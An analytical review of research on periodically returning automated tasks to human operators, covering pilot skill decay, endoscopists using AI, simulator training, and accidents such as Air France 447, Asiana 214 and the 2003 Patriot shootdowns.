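The fifth guideline is firm advice based on a weak result. People noticed the fewest lapses in fuel management, the task that needed the most diagnosis. But Parasuraman and colleagues thought the differences between tasks probably reflected how easy the lapses were to see. A pump that stays broken for 90 seconds instead of 60 is harder to notice than an aircraft symbol that drifts from the centre.

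The ninth guideline has a similar problem. Gluckman's experiment on sharing tasks could not show that sharing a task harms awareness, because it did not measure awareness. Carmody and Gluckman's experiment did measure awareness, but it automated whole tasks, so it could not show this either.

Only the sixth, seventh and eighth guidelines deal directly with when a task should be transferred, and they don't specify an interval. None of the 13 lists conditions in which control should not be returned. A chart of possible designs marks some combinations as having little or no data. The guidelines are therefore a reasonable list of things to test, but they aren't enough to write an operating procedure.

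### When a return is unsafe or impossible

The moment a threat appears is a bad time to return a task to an operator. In Scallen and Hancock's simulation, people tracked worse when a target first appeared, even when control had not changed. If a submarine surfaces near the patrol aircraft five minutes before the engineer is due to take back control of the engines, the software should keep control. If he already has control, he needs a quick way to return it to the software.

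A rule that cancels returns of control when workload is high would avoid the most dangerous handovers, but crews on busy operations would then rarely practise. They could make up the missed returns on quieter flights. A crew with few quiet flights will probably have to practise in a simulator instead.

Confusion over who has control is also dangerous, and the Navy experiments mostly avoided it by making each change obvious. In Gluckman's experiment, a beep and a yellow message gave 15 seconds' warning, and a second beep marked the change. An aircraft system could also require the engineer to accept control of the engines before the software gives it up. If the engineer didn't respond, the software would keep control and report that the handover had failed.

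Some tasks leave no time for a person to take over and act. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second that appears 15 kilometres from a ship will arrive in 50 seconds. The drivers in Merat's experiment needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady a car after a handover. If a defence operator needed as long to get his bearings, he would have 10 to 15 seconds left to choose a response and carry it out. If the missile appeared at 9 kilometres, it would arrive in 30 seconds, before he was ready.

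Morrison briefly discusses such cases as "emergency logic", in which the system acts without waiting for the pilot. Morrison also cites the view that pilots should at least give informed consent to critical actions such as launching weapons. These two positions conflict if a defensive weapon has to fire before anyone can consent. The crew would then have to decide in advance when the system may act on its own. They could practise judging simulated targets while the real defences stayed automatic. This might help them recognise a mistaken engagement, but it wouldn't make them fast enough to replace the system.

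### One operator, eight vehicles

Even safe returns take time, and the time adds up when one person supervises several machines. Suppose the engineer moves to a ground station and supervises eight drones, each with one automated task. He gives each task ten manual minutes in every 90, the proportion in the 40-10-40 experiment. If he can control only one drone by hand at a time, then

manual time = 8 × 10 = 80 minutes in every 90.

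An operator who flew each of eight drones manually for ten minutes in every 90-minute cycle would spend 89% of his shift on manual control. He would have ten minutes left in each cycle to supervise all eight without flying any of them. With nine drones he would have no time left, and ten would need more time than the cycle has. These figures don't include the handovers. If he needed one minute to prepare for each return of control, eight drones would take up 88 of the 90 minutes.

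The engineer would probably supervise less well too. While he controlled one drone, he would have seven others to watch, and people are worse at monitoring other tasks when they have more manual work. Controlling a drone manually might make him more attentive to its gauges afterwards, but he would immediately become busy with the next drone, so much of the benefit could fade before he had time to use it.

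The number of switches is less of an obstacle. Returning control eight times in 90 minutes takes 16 switches, or between three and four every 20 minutes. That is near the low end of the range in Hilburn's experiment, where performance was worse with more switches.

To keep manual work below a quarter of the shift, the engineer could follow this schedule for only two drones, or take back all eight for less than three minutes each, if such short periods helped. Adding operators would also work, but it would give up much of the saving that led the squadron to assign eight drones to one person.

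Returning control of one drone would require less switching than returning all eight, and the benefit might carry over to the other seven. This is plausible if all eight have similar gauges and faults, because the engineer would be practising the same response. An experimenter could test this by having operators control one drone by hand for ten minutes, then introducing silent faults in the other seven. The experimenter would compare how many faults these operators caught with how many were caught by operators who had no manual period.

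## Studies of manual skill in working professionals

Researchers studying adaptive automation have hardly ever tested whether operators keep their skills over months, so most of the evidence on skill decay comes from people who use automation at work. Airline pilots are the most studied group. They learn to fly by hand and then spend years supervising an autopilot, and researchers can test their manual flying in a certified simulator with the automation switched off. This shows how well pilots fly now, but it is much harder to show how well they would have flown with more practice.

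### Sixteen pilots without their automation

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. It distinguishes hand-eye skills, which consist of scanning the instruments and moving the controls, from cognitive skills, which include keeping track of the aircraft's position, remembering the next step and recognising a fault. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) had retested pilots after four months without flying and found that their hand-eye skills survived surprisingly well but their cognitive skills deteriorated significantly.

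Airline pilots seldom stop flying for four months, but they can go for years without using some of their skills. Eleven of the sixteen pilots said they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to stay sharp. Only two ever also switched off the flight director, a display that calculates which way to steer. Pilots who follow it move the controls themselves but don't have to work out where to go. None of the sixteen practised navigating without the flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft's progress along it.

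The pilots mostly flew well by hand. During the arrival, they left their assigned course only once in 96 hand-flown attempts. They missed a target speed by more than 10 knots in 18 of 96 hand-flown attempts, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, but the researchers found no significant effect of automation in this phase.

Speed control was worse in the missed approach, the climb away from an abandoned landing. Pilots missed 12 of 32 target speeds with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but only 2 of 32 with both off. If they had lost manual skill, they should have done worse without these aids. They seem instead to have had trouble combining manual steering with automatic thrust. A squadron that returns only part of the engine controls to its flight engineer could create a similar problem.

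Pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer. Only one of the sixteen completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Seven misplaced the point at which they had to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Nearly all of them could still tune a beacon and fly to it, but they made the serious errors when they failed to check the chart and work out what had to happen next.

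Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the warnings for them. The pilots commented on almost all the faults but often handled them badly. When the altimeter began to lag, twelve pilots followed it away from their assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit were working. When every airspeed reading became wrong, all but one pilot slowed down until the stall warning shook the control column. Half of them set off the warning at least four times, and only five added thrust the first time.

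These pilots had less difficulty noticing a fault than understanding it, though people in a simulator expect something to go wrong and may notice it unusually quickly. If the engineer on patrol also finds understanding harder, an alarm for the rising oil temperature would help him notice the fault but leave him with the harder task of understanding it.

The contrast between hand-eye and cognitive skills matches the result of the older experiment, but Casner and colleagues could not measure decay directly. They had no scores from before the pilots moved to automated aircraft and no comparison group that flew without automation. The cognitive tasks may also have been harder to begin with, since contradictory airspeed readings would probably confuse even some pilots who navigated by hand every week.

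Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (*r* = .56), but with only sixteen pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about .1 to .8. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their cognitive skills if they actively follow what the computer is doing. If so, attentive supervision could replace some manual practice. However, the pilots' thoughts and errors were recorded in the same session, so distraction could have caused the errors without any loss of skill.

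Hand control also looks less secure when the standard is stricter. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a test in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill, but their performance on all five manoeuvres was below the level required for a US airline transport certificate. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, so a pilot could fly quite inaccurately without making one.

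### Recent practice and steady airspeed

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, investigated whether practice explains why some pilots fly better by hand than others. He recruited 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one airline. In a simulator, each pilot flew an instrument approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down, and then had to climb away because cloud hid the runway. They flew without an autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. In the previous month, they had flown between zero and ten manual approaches, three on average.

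Examiners judged the manual flying of 22% of the pilots to be tolerable but notably weak, although all the pilots had just passed their regular licence check. These judgements seem dependable, because a second examiner watched 16 of the flights and put 15 of the pilots in the same category as the first examiner had.

Total flying hours did not predict performance. Among pilots with similar total hours, those who had flown more manual approaches in the past month held a steadier airspeed on the approach (*r* = −.44). Recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the variation in airspeed control. Ebbatson considered the result important because poor speed control is a factor in many accidents involving manual flying. Long experience with older, less automated aircraft had no detectable effect on how accurately pilots held their speed, height or course.

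Ebbatson concluded that recent practice matters more than practice accumulated over a career, but his statistics support this less firmly than they seem to. He calculated about 74 measures of performance, most of which describe how pilots moved the controls. Twelve were significantly related to recent practice and six to long-term manual experience. The printed p-values match one-sided tests for recent practice but two-sided tests for long-term experience. With two-sided tests for both, the counts would be five and six, and chance alone would produce about four significant results for each.

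The airspeed result is still significant on a two-sided test (*p* ≈ .003). It would also remain significant after correction for the 14 measures of flying accuracy, though not for all 74 measures. It is therefore reasonable to think that recent practice helps pilots control their speed. The thesis gives much weaker evidence that earlier experience doesn't matter.

### Long-haul and short-haul pilots

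Ebbatson's pilots flew short routes, and he suggested repeating the work with long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested both short-haul and long-haul pilots. A European airline selected 126 of its pilots at random, which avoided the risk that only confident pilots would volunteer. Each pilot flew a simulated approach to Munich by hand after the autopilot and flight director had failed.

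Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, give the averages for each group:

| Group | Pilots | Age | Years since flight school | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30.1 | 5.8 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43.0 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36.4 | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 49.8 | 24.4 | 3.5 |

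The long-haul pilots followed the approach path less accurately than the short-haul pilots. Whether a pilot flew long-haul or short-haul predicted accuracy better than any other variable, and Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that recent practice matters more than total flying hours or time since flight school. Age probably does not explain the whole difference, because the short-haul captains were more than six years older than the long-haul first officers but landed about seven times as often.

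In 2014, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues had compared only the two extremes in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, apparently using some of the same pilots. Seven of 27 long-haul captains exceeded the limits for a licence test, compared with two of 30 short-haul first officers. That difference could just about be due to chance (*p* ≈ .07 on an exact test), but the captains' typical deviation from the approach path was more than twice that of the first officers, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

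Some of the difference may reflect how pilots chose to fly. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018) distinguished pilots who kept correcting small errors from pilots who let a small, steady error stand. In vertical control, constant correction was the main strategy in 78% of cases among short-haul pilots and 57% among long-haul pilots. Tolerating a steady error takes less effort, and a pilot can do it deliberately. But the researchers had asked everyone to fly as accurately as possible, so a deliberate choice probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

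### Why the comparisons don't prove cause

Ebbatson's pilots partly chose how often they flew by hand. Pilots who find manual flying easy may switch off the autopilot more often, in which case their skill explains how much they practise. Ebbatson notes that routes, seniority, absence and weather also affect the number of manual approaches, and some of these may be related to skill in other ways. The pilots also reported their totals from memory. Ebbatson recommends that future studies test the same pilots repeatedly as they move from older aircraft to highly automated ones, which would make these problems matter less.

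Self-selection is a smaller problem in the comparison of fleets, because a long-haul pilot can't choose to land sixteen times a month. But the long-haul pilots flew the Airbus A340, which is more than four times as heavy as the A320 that the short-haul pilots flew. Airbus designed the two aircraft to handle alike, and the researchers assumed that pilots could fly them equally precisely but acknowledge that the difference in type could have affected the results.

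The pilots' training also differed, at least in the comparison of extremes. All of them had four simulator sessions a year, but the captains' last two had focused on operational decisions, while the first officers had reportedly practised manual flying. The first officers may have done better because of this recent training rather than their landings.

Haslbeck and Hoermann recommend that long-haul pilots fly in mixed fleets or move to short-haul work more often. An airline could run this as an experiment by choosing at random which pilots moved first and testing everyone in the same simulator before and after.

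### Flight planning by hand and by computer

Researchers can control practice more easily if they teach people a new skill. Volz (2018) did this with flight planning at Iowa State University in *Cognitive skill degradation*.

Volz first interviewed six pilots to find out which planning skills would be most vulnerable without practice. She identified calculation, such as working out headings, flying times and fuel, and estimation, or knowing roughly what the answer should be. Pilots use estimation to catch a wrong answer from the computer, for example after someone has entered the wrong distance. If they learn to estimate by calculating, giving up the calculations could make them worse at supervising the computer, even if they never again need to calculate fuel by hand.

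Volz then taught flight planning to students who had never done it. They worked with a circular slide rule that pilots use for such calculations, and she tested them five times, two weeks apart. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last sessions. In the middle three, one group continued by hand, another used a computer program, and a third alternated between the two. *An Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Information Automation*, a conference paper on the experiment, reports that students were assigned to groups at random. Of the 59 students who started, 46 finished.

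Performance fell most among the students who had used only the program, and they also reported the highest workload. The students who had worked by hand throughout lost the least and reported the lowest workload. The alternating group, whose training was the closest in these studies to a periodic return of control, was in between. Because the students were randomly assigned to groups, this result is better evidence that practice preserves a skill than either comparison between pilots.

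The study provides little evidence about how much practice is enough. In the three middle sessions, the alternating group worked by hand once or twice, depending on which method came first. Their last manual session was four weeks before the final test if they did so once, and two weeks before if they did so twice, as it was for the students who always worked by hand. Comparing groups that practised equally often but stopped at different times would show whether the number of sessions or the time since the last one matters more.

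The students were also beginners. Volz trained them to a common standard before the first test, but some of the difference between the groups may come from the program's users missing practice, as in the life-support experiment by Manzey and his colleagues, rather than losing skill. Experienced engineers would probably lose skill more slowly.

The group that used only the program worked on the same kind of problem every two weeks but did not maintain the skill. This is some evidence against the suggestion by Casner and colleagues that pilots can stay proficient by following what the automation does. But a person can enter figures into a program without thinking about the answer. Volz did not test a group that had to estimate each answer before seeing it. Estimating would be closer to attentive supervision and would take a crew only a few seconds.

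### Endoscopists before and after AI

Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. During a colonoscopy, the doctor searches the bowel with a camera, and the AI marks possible polyps on the screen. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

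In the three months before they began using the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the next three months they used the AI on only some days, and they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it, or 22.4%. The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could explain the drop. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have left the doctors tired or rushed. The patients may also have differed. Even with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations in the second period, lower than their unaided rate in the first. Since AI assistance usually raises detection, this suggests adenomas were rarer or the doctors busier in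 the second period. It doesn't rule out a loss of skill, because doctors who searched less carefully might also find less with the AI.

If the AI did make the doctors worse, the result is discouraging for periodic return. Their detection rate fell even though they still did 47% of their examinations without the AI in the second period, a far larger share than the ten minutes of manual control in 90 in the Navy experiments.

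Three months also seems too short for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to forget what an adenoma looks like. It is more plausible that they got into the habit of waiting for a marker on the screen, and searched less actively on days when none would appear. Breaking that habit might take several weeks of unaided work rather than alternate days, or a reminder at the start of each unaided session. Navy sonar operators whose software marks likely contacts could develop the same habit. A navy could check for it by comparing how well they detect contacts unaided before and after the software is introduced.

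### Simulator sessions and training with failures

Simulator sessions are the main alternative to the periodic return of control for maintaining skill. In *Counteracting skill decay*, Annette Kluge and Barbara Frank (2014) compared four kinds of refresher training for people who had learned to run a simulated process plant, and found that refreshers reduced skill loss. Because these people had run a plant only in an experiment, the results can't show how often an experienced crew needs a refresher.

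The airline studies suggest that the content of a session matters a great deal. Four simulator sessions a year did not make the long-haul captains as accurate as the short-haul first officers, but the captains had reportedly spent their recent sessions on other things. In Casner and colleagues' experiment, seven of the sixteen pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, but they handled the three faults no better than the other nine. With so few pilots, only a large benefit would have been visible. Casner and colleagues suggest another possible reason, which is that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

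A squadron may not need a full simulator to maintain cognitive skills, since Casner and colleagues cite evidence that training on a computer could do so. While waiting for a flight, an engineer could sit at a desk and practise diagnosing an overheating engine, with a different cause each time. He would still need the aircraft or a realistic simulator to practise handling the controls.

Another alternative is to let the automation fail during training. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) did this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* with 24 people who used a diagnostic aid in a process-control simulation. People who had experienced rare failures of the aid in training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but the training did not eliminate the risk of following wrong advice. An early wrong diagnosis had a similar benefit in the later life-support experiment.

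Training with failures mainly teaches people to check. It might lead the engineer to look at the oil gauge more often, but it would not by itself teach him how to bring the temperature down. A simulator session could do both, without anyone making the real software fail in flight, if the instructor made the simulated software fail silently and then let the engineer find the fault, diagnose it and run the engine by hand.

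### How much practice, and of what

None of this research establishes a dose, meaning how much practice people need and how often.

| Remedy | What people practise | Amount that researchers have studied | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic return | Routine work on a healthy system | Ten minutes in 90 for attention, or one or two manual sessions in eight weeks for flight planning | Whether short spells preserve an expert's skill |
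| Simulator refreshers | Whatever the instructor includes | Four sessions a year at one airline | No comparison with more or fewer sessions |
| Training with failures | Checking the automation | A few failures, followed by a few hours of work at most | Whether checking lasts through months without a failure |
| Attentive supervision | Following and predicting the automation | No controlled amount | Whether people can keep it up |

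The landing counts in the long-haul comparison shouldn't be used as a rule for how much practice pilots need. The long-haul pilots flew less accurately after two to four landings a month than the short-haul pilots did after sixteen. Nobody tested pilots who made eight, so the benefit could level off anywhere between four and sixteen. Hand control and fault diagnosis probably need different amounts of practice. If the 1971 experiment is a guide, the engineer needs only occasional practice at operating the oil cooler but more frequent practice at working out why an engine is overheating.

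Ebbatson's airspeed result is some evidence that routine manual work helps in an emergency. His pilots had presumably flown nearly all their recent manual approaches with both engines running, yet those who had flown more of them held a steadier speed on one engine. Holding a speed takes much the same scanning and small corrections with one engine or two. Diagnosis has less in common with routine work, because operators have no faults to diagnose when the system is working normally.

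By a rough calculation, periodic returns of control would give an engineer little practice at diagnosis. An engineer who flies 300 hours of patrols a year and takes back the engines for ten minutes in every hour gets 50 hours of manual control a year. If the engines develop a fault that needs his attention once in every 1,000 hours, he will meet one during manual control about once in 20 years. A single simulator session with five faults would give him as many faults to diagnose as about 100 years of periodic returns.

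The 50 manual hours would still keep the operator familiar with how a healthy engine responds, which should help him recognise a faulty one, but he would have to use a simulator to learn what can cause a fault.

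## Accidents, crew reports and the rules adopted in service

Accident reports describe what happened when crews had to take over from automation in actual flights. The two best-documented airline cases are Air France 447, where the automation disconnected with a loud warning, and Asiana 214, where it stopped controlling the aircraft's speed and nobody in the cockpit noticed.

### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnected. The captain was resting, and one of the two co-pilots took the controls at once. He pulled the nose up and mostly kept it up. In less than a minute the aircraft had climbed steeply, lost speed and begun to stall, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the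 sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

The French accident investigator, the BEA, published its final report in 2012. The pilots quickly noticed that something was wrong. They had been discussing the weather and had just turned to avoid some of it, and the cockpit recording contained no signs of drowsiness. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, one of them said that they had lost the speeds. They lost track of what the aircraft was doing only after they had taken control. The pilot flying was absorbed in keeping the wings level, while his colleague read out a stream of messages from the warning display. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend, but neither identified the stall, although the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

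The pilots could have recovered the aircraft if they had understood what it was doing. The engines and control surfaces responded normally throughout, and the left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) is therefore misleading when it cites the crash as an out-of-the-loop accident in which the operators were "powerless to act".

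The stall warning also misled the crew. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings that trigger the warning, and it stopped. Lowering the nose, which was the right response, made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot apparently reacted by pulling the nose back up. More practice might have helped him ignore the restarted warning, but a better warning system would have helped every crew.

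Both co-pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months. However, the exercise was set shortly after take-off, triggered no alarms, and followed a scenario they knew in advance. Neither had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude. The co-pilot in the left seat had flown the outward leg to Rio because he needed a recent landing to keep his qualification valid. This satisfied the rule on recent practice but did not prepare him for this failure.

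Periodic return of control on ordinary flights could not easily have filled the gap. Aircraft at these altitudes fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically, and the rules for such airspace normally require an automatic system to hold the altitude in cruise. Pilots can hand-fly the climb and the approach, but they have to use a simulator to practise handling a jet at 35,000 feet. The BEA recommended that European regulators require regular exercises in manual handling near the stall, including at high altitude.

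### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 was too high as it approached San Francisco in clear weather. According to *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the pilot flying tried to descend faster but selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft start to climb, because it was below the altitude set in the system. He then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode in which it no longer adjusted the engines to hold a chosen speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

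At 500 feet the speed had just fallen to the correct 137 knots, but the engines were still idling. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from the board's meeting on the accident, gives the speed as 110 knots at 90 feet, when the instructor called out "speed". At the descent rate recorded at 500 feet, the aircraft would have taken about 20 seconds to reach that height. The crew had noticed the problem at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when it was too late. The aircraft hit a seawall, and three passengers died.

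This accident resembles the flight engineer's silent fault more closely than Air France 447 does. The pilot was steering by hand and had good reason to watch his speed, but he thought the automation was still controlling it. Montgomery's laboratory measure of mode errors excluded this kind of mistake.

Asiana's policy was to use automation as much as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) concluded that if the pilot had flown the 777 by hand more often in training, he would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014), a letter to the airline, asked it to provide for more manual flight "both in training and in line operations". Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214* quotes the board's reasoning that flying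 by hand before the last 1,000 feet would help pilots cope with the changes in speed and path common at major airports.

That is effectively a recommendation for periodic return of control, but it is based on a judgement about what one pilot would have done. Other changes might also have prevented the accident. The crew were tired, and the instructor was supervising a trainee for the first time. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilot flying had previously attempted a visual approach in the 777 without electronic guidance on his descent path only in a simulator. The board also called for a simpler autothrottle and a low-speed alert for use during approaches.

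The kind of manual practice also matters. A pilot who steers by hand on every approach while the autothrottle holds the speed would get little practice at the task the Asiana crew neglected. In the simulator study by Casner and colleagues, pilots missed more target speeds during an abandoned landing when thrust was automatic than when they controlled it themselves. An airline that wants its pilots to notice a falling speed should have them switch off the autothrottle too.

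### Patriot crews in 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground. During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 and killed both of its crew. On 2 April, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 returning from a mission. Between these two shootings, the pilot of an American F-16 fired a missile at a Patriot battery's radar after receiving a warning that a hostile radar was targeting him.

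Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, explain that Patriot has two modes. In the semi-automatic mode, an operator has to approve each launch. In the automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator vetoes the launch within about 15 seconds. Crews typically left the system in automatic. Patriot radars working close together were known to produce false targets, and 15 seconds was too short for a crew to rule one out or to check by other means whether an aircraft was friendly. After the investigations, the Army admitted that it had no standard for Patriot training, that its procedures for automatic operation were unclear, and that operators commonly lost awareness of the aircraft they were tracking.

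Cummings and her co-authors attribute the shootings to the automatic mode, but the Tornado case may not fit. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire after the system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. If so, the crew chose to fire based on the system's wrong label. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, with little attention to spotting false alarms. Requiring consent for every launch would not have helped a crew with no independent way to judge the label.

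John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootings for the Army and returned to them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He argued that the Army had given its crews a monitoring job that people do badly and had failed to train them for it. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automatic in practice. He wanted the Army to rethink the operators' role and to replace routine drills with training that developed expertise.

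The crews' job was harder than it looked because friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles. A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the batteries had tracked every sortie once and mistaken only one in 10,000 for a missile, they would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. A crew that knew only that the system was right 99.99% of the time would have had little reason to doubt any particular label, although nearly a third of the "missiles" would have been friendly aircraft.

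Periodic return of control might suit part of a Patriot crew's job. Cummings and colleagues give the example of switching automation off for a time once an hour to maintain vigilance, but they report no test of it. A Patriot crew could do something similar in quiet periods by classifying each aircraft before seeing the system's label. Nearly everything in the sky is friendly, so the crew would get plenty of practice at recognising friendly aircraft, a skill they need, whereas an engineer running a healthy engine gets little practice at handling faults. The crew would still need simulated missiles mixed in, or they would learn to call everything friendly. Neither exercise would make them fast enough to handle a heavy missile attack by hand.

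### Boredom among operators of uncrewed vehicles

The Patriot shootings involved a few seconds of pressure, but most supervision of military automation is uneventful. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Mary Cummings and colleagues had volunteers each supervise a simulated team of uncrewed vehicles for four hours. The vehicles mostly planned their own work, and the volunteer had to act only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

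Volunteers spent almost half of the time distracted, and they found it harder to stay focused on the task as the session went on. The best performer was attentive for most of the session, but the second best scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for nearly a third of it. He seems to have managed this by returning to the task at regular intervals and paying just enough attention to help the automation when necessary.

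One participant's habits are weak evidence, but the result suggests that an operator doesn't have to concentrate for the whole shift if he checks often enough. Moray and Inagaki made the same point about sampling. It also suggests a simpler alternative to periodic return, in which the engineer reads a novel and looks up at the gauges every few minutes. Whether that would be safe depends on how quickly a fault develops. Volunteers in the simulation could look away and rely on being called back, because much of their work was responding to events that the system brought up, but a silent fault would not alert an engineer.

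The experiment compared different workloads but did not return an automated task to anyone, so it can't show whether ten minutes of flying one vehicle by hand would have reduced distraction afterwards. For an operator with several vehicles, these periods of manual flying would also soon fill the shift.

### What accident and incident records leave out

Investigators usually begin with a failure and work backwards, so they see few cases where a crew took over successfully. The Air France 447 investigation is unusual because the BEA also looked for similar events. Between May 2008 and March 2009, Air France crews on the same family of aircraft had reported nine cases of unreliable airspeed in cruise. After the accident, the airline searched its flight recordings and found six more that nobody had described in a safety report, and none of the 15 flights crashed.

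Fifteen successes sound reassuring, but they are too few to establish that the risk was low. If each such event had a 10% chance of ending in a crash, the chance of getting through 15 of them safely would be

0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21,

or about one in five. The successes also hid a weakness. In the earlier events that the BEA studied, crews had generally not carried out the emergency procedure for unreliable airspeed, and almost all of those who heard a stall warning had considered it irrelevant. Because these flights had stayed close to their intended path, the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities believed that the procedure was controlling the risk. A count of successful takeovers is therefore much more useful if it includes what the crews actually did.

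Voluntary reports cover many more events, but they depend on what people notice and choose to write down. In *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, Gawron (2019) summarises Debra Jones and Mica Endsley's analysis of 143 incidents that crews and controllers reported in the United States between 1986 and 1992. Failure to monitor was the most common error of situation awareness, and its most common cause was distraction by another task. Gawron gives the example of an Eastern Air Lines jet that crashed near Miami in 1972. Its crew were busy with a faulty landing-gear light and did not notice that the autopilot had stopped holding their altitude.

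This pattern fits the engineer on patrol, and it supports the view that complacency results from divided attention more than from boredom. But the reports probably understate boredom, because a pilot can easily remember dealing with a landing-gear light, and he may not realise, or want to admit, that he was daydreaming.

Hindsight can also distort how investigators judge a crew's trust in automation. In *Staying on Top of Automation*, Daeunert (2024), a former safety manager at Frankfurt's control tower, imagines a controller whose software recommends something that seems wrong. If the result is bad, his managers ask why he ignored his training if he followed the recommendation, or why he ignored an expensive system if he rejected it. Investigators may judge crews in a similar way. Once they know that a crew trusted the automation and crashed, that trust looks excessive, even if the same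 trust had served hundreds of other crews well.

A factor that appears in many accidents is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Investigators listed automation reliance as a factor in the Asiana crash, and one of them told the Flight Safety Foundation that such reliance had appeared in other accidents. But pilots rely on automation during nearly every airline flight. To show that reliance raises the risk, researchers would need to know how often equally reliant crews land without trouble.

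### From a working group to a rule

A joint government and industry group in the United States tried to make that comparison in a 2013 report on how pilots use flight path management systems, meaning the autopilot, autothrottle and related equipment. The report drew on 46 accidents and major incidents, 734 voluntary reports, and observers' notes from more than 9,000 ordinary flights. According to an Associated Press account of a 2011 draft, pilots had trouble flying by hand or made mistakes with the automation in more than 60% of the accidents and 30% of the major incidents.

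The difference between 60% and 30% might mean that such mistakes turn incidents into accidents. But investigators also look harder for mistakes after a crash, which could produce the same difference. The observations of ordinary flights are more helpful because they include crews who coped. The group found that pilots frequently deal with risks before they become serious, and that the aviation system depends on this work, almost none of which appears in accident records.

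The group recommended that pilots have opportunities to practise manual flying and that training and checks cover it directly. It also wanted airline policies to focus on managing the aircraft's path instead of on the automated systems. That focus lets pilots use whatever mix of manual and automatic control suits the situation.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had already issued a safety alert on manual flying in January 2013. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when workload was low and the aircraft was outside the high-altitude airspace where the autopilot normally has to hold altitude. Airlines did not have to follow the alert, and it did not specify how many approaches or hours pilots should fly by hand.

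The timing in the alert is cautious, and it agrees with the laboratory result that pilots monitored better when they took back a display during the easy part of a flight. But manual flying only in good conditions may leave pilots unprepared for the moments when they will need it. The FAA left the more difficult practice to simulators. In November 2013 it adopted a rule that requires airline pilots to train in several manoeuvres, and airlines have had to comply since March 2019. Pilots have to practise, by hand:

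- slow flight
- flight with unreliable airspeed
- instrument departures and arrivals
- recovery from a full stall and other upsets
- recovery from a bounced landing

The second and fourth items closely match what the Air France pilots lacked, but the rule doesn't guarantee that the practice will transfer. If an airline runs the unreliable-airspeed exercise at low altitude and tells its pilots what to expect, it could repeat the weakness the BEA found.

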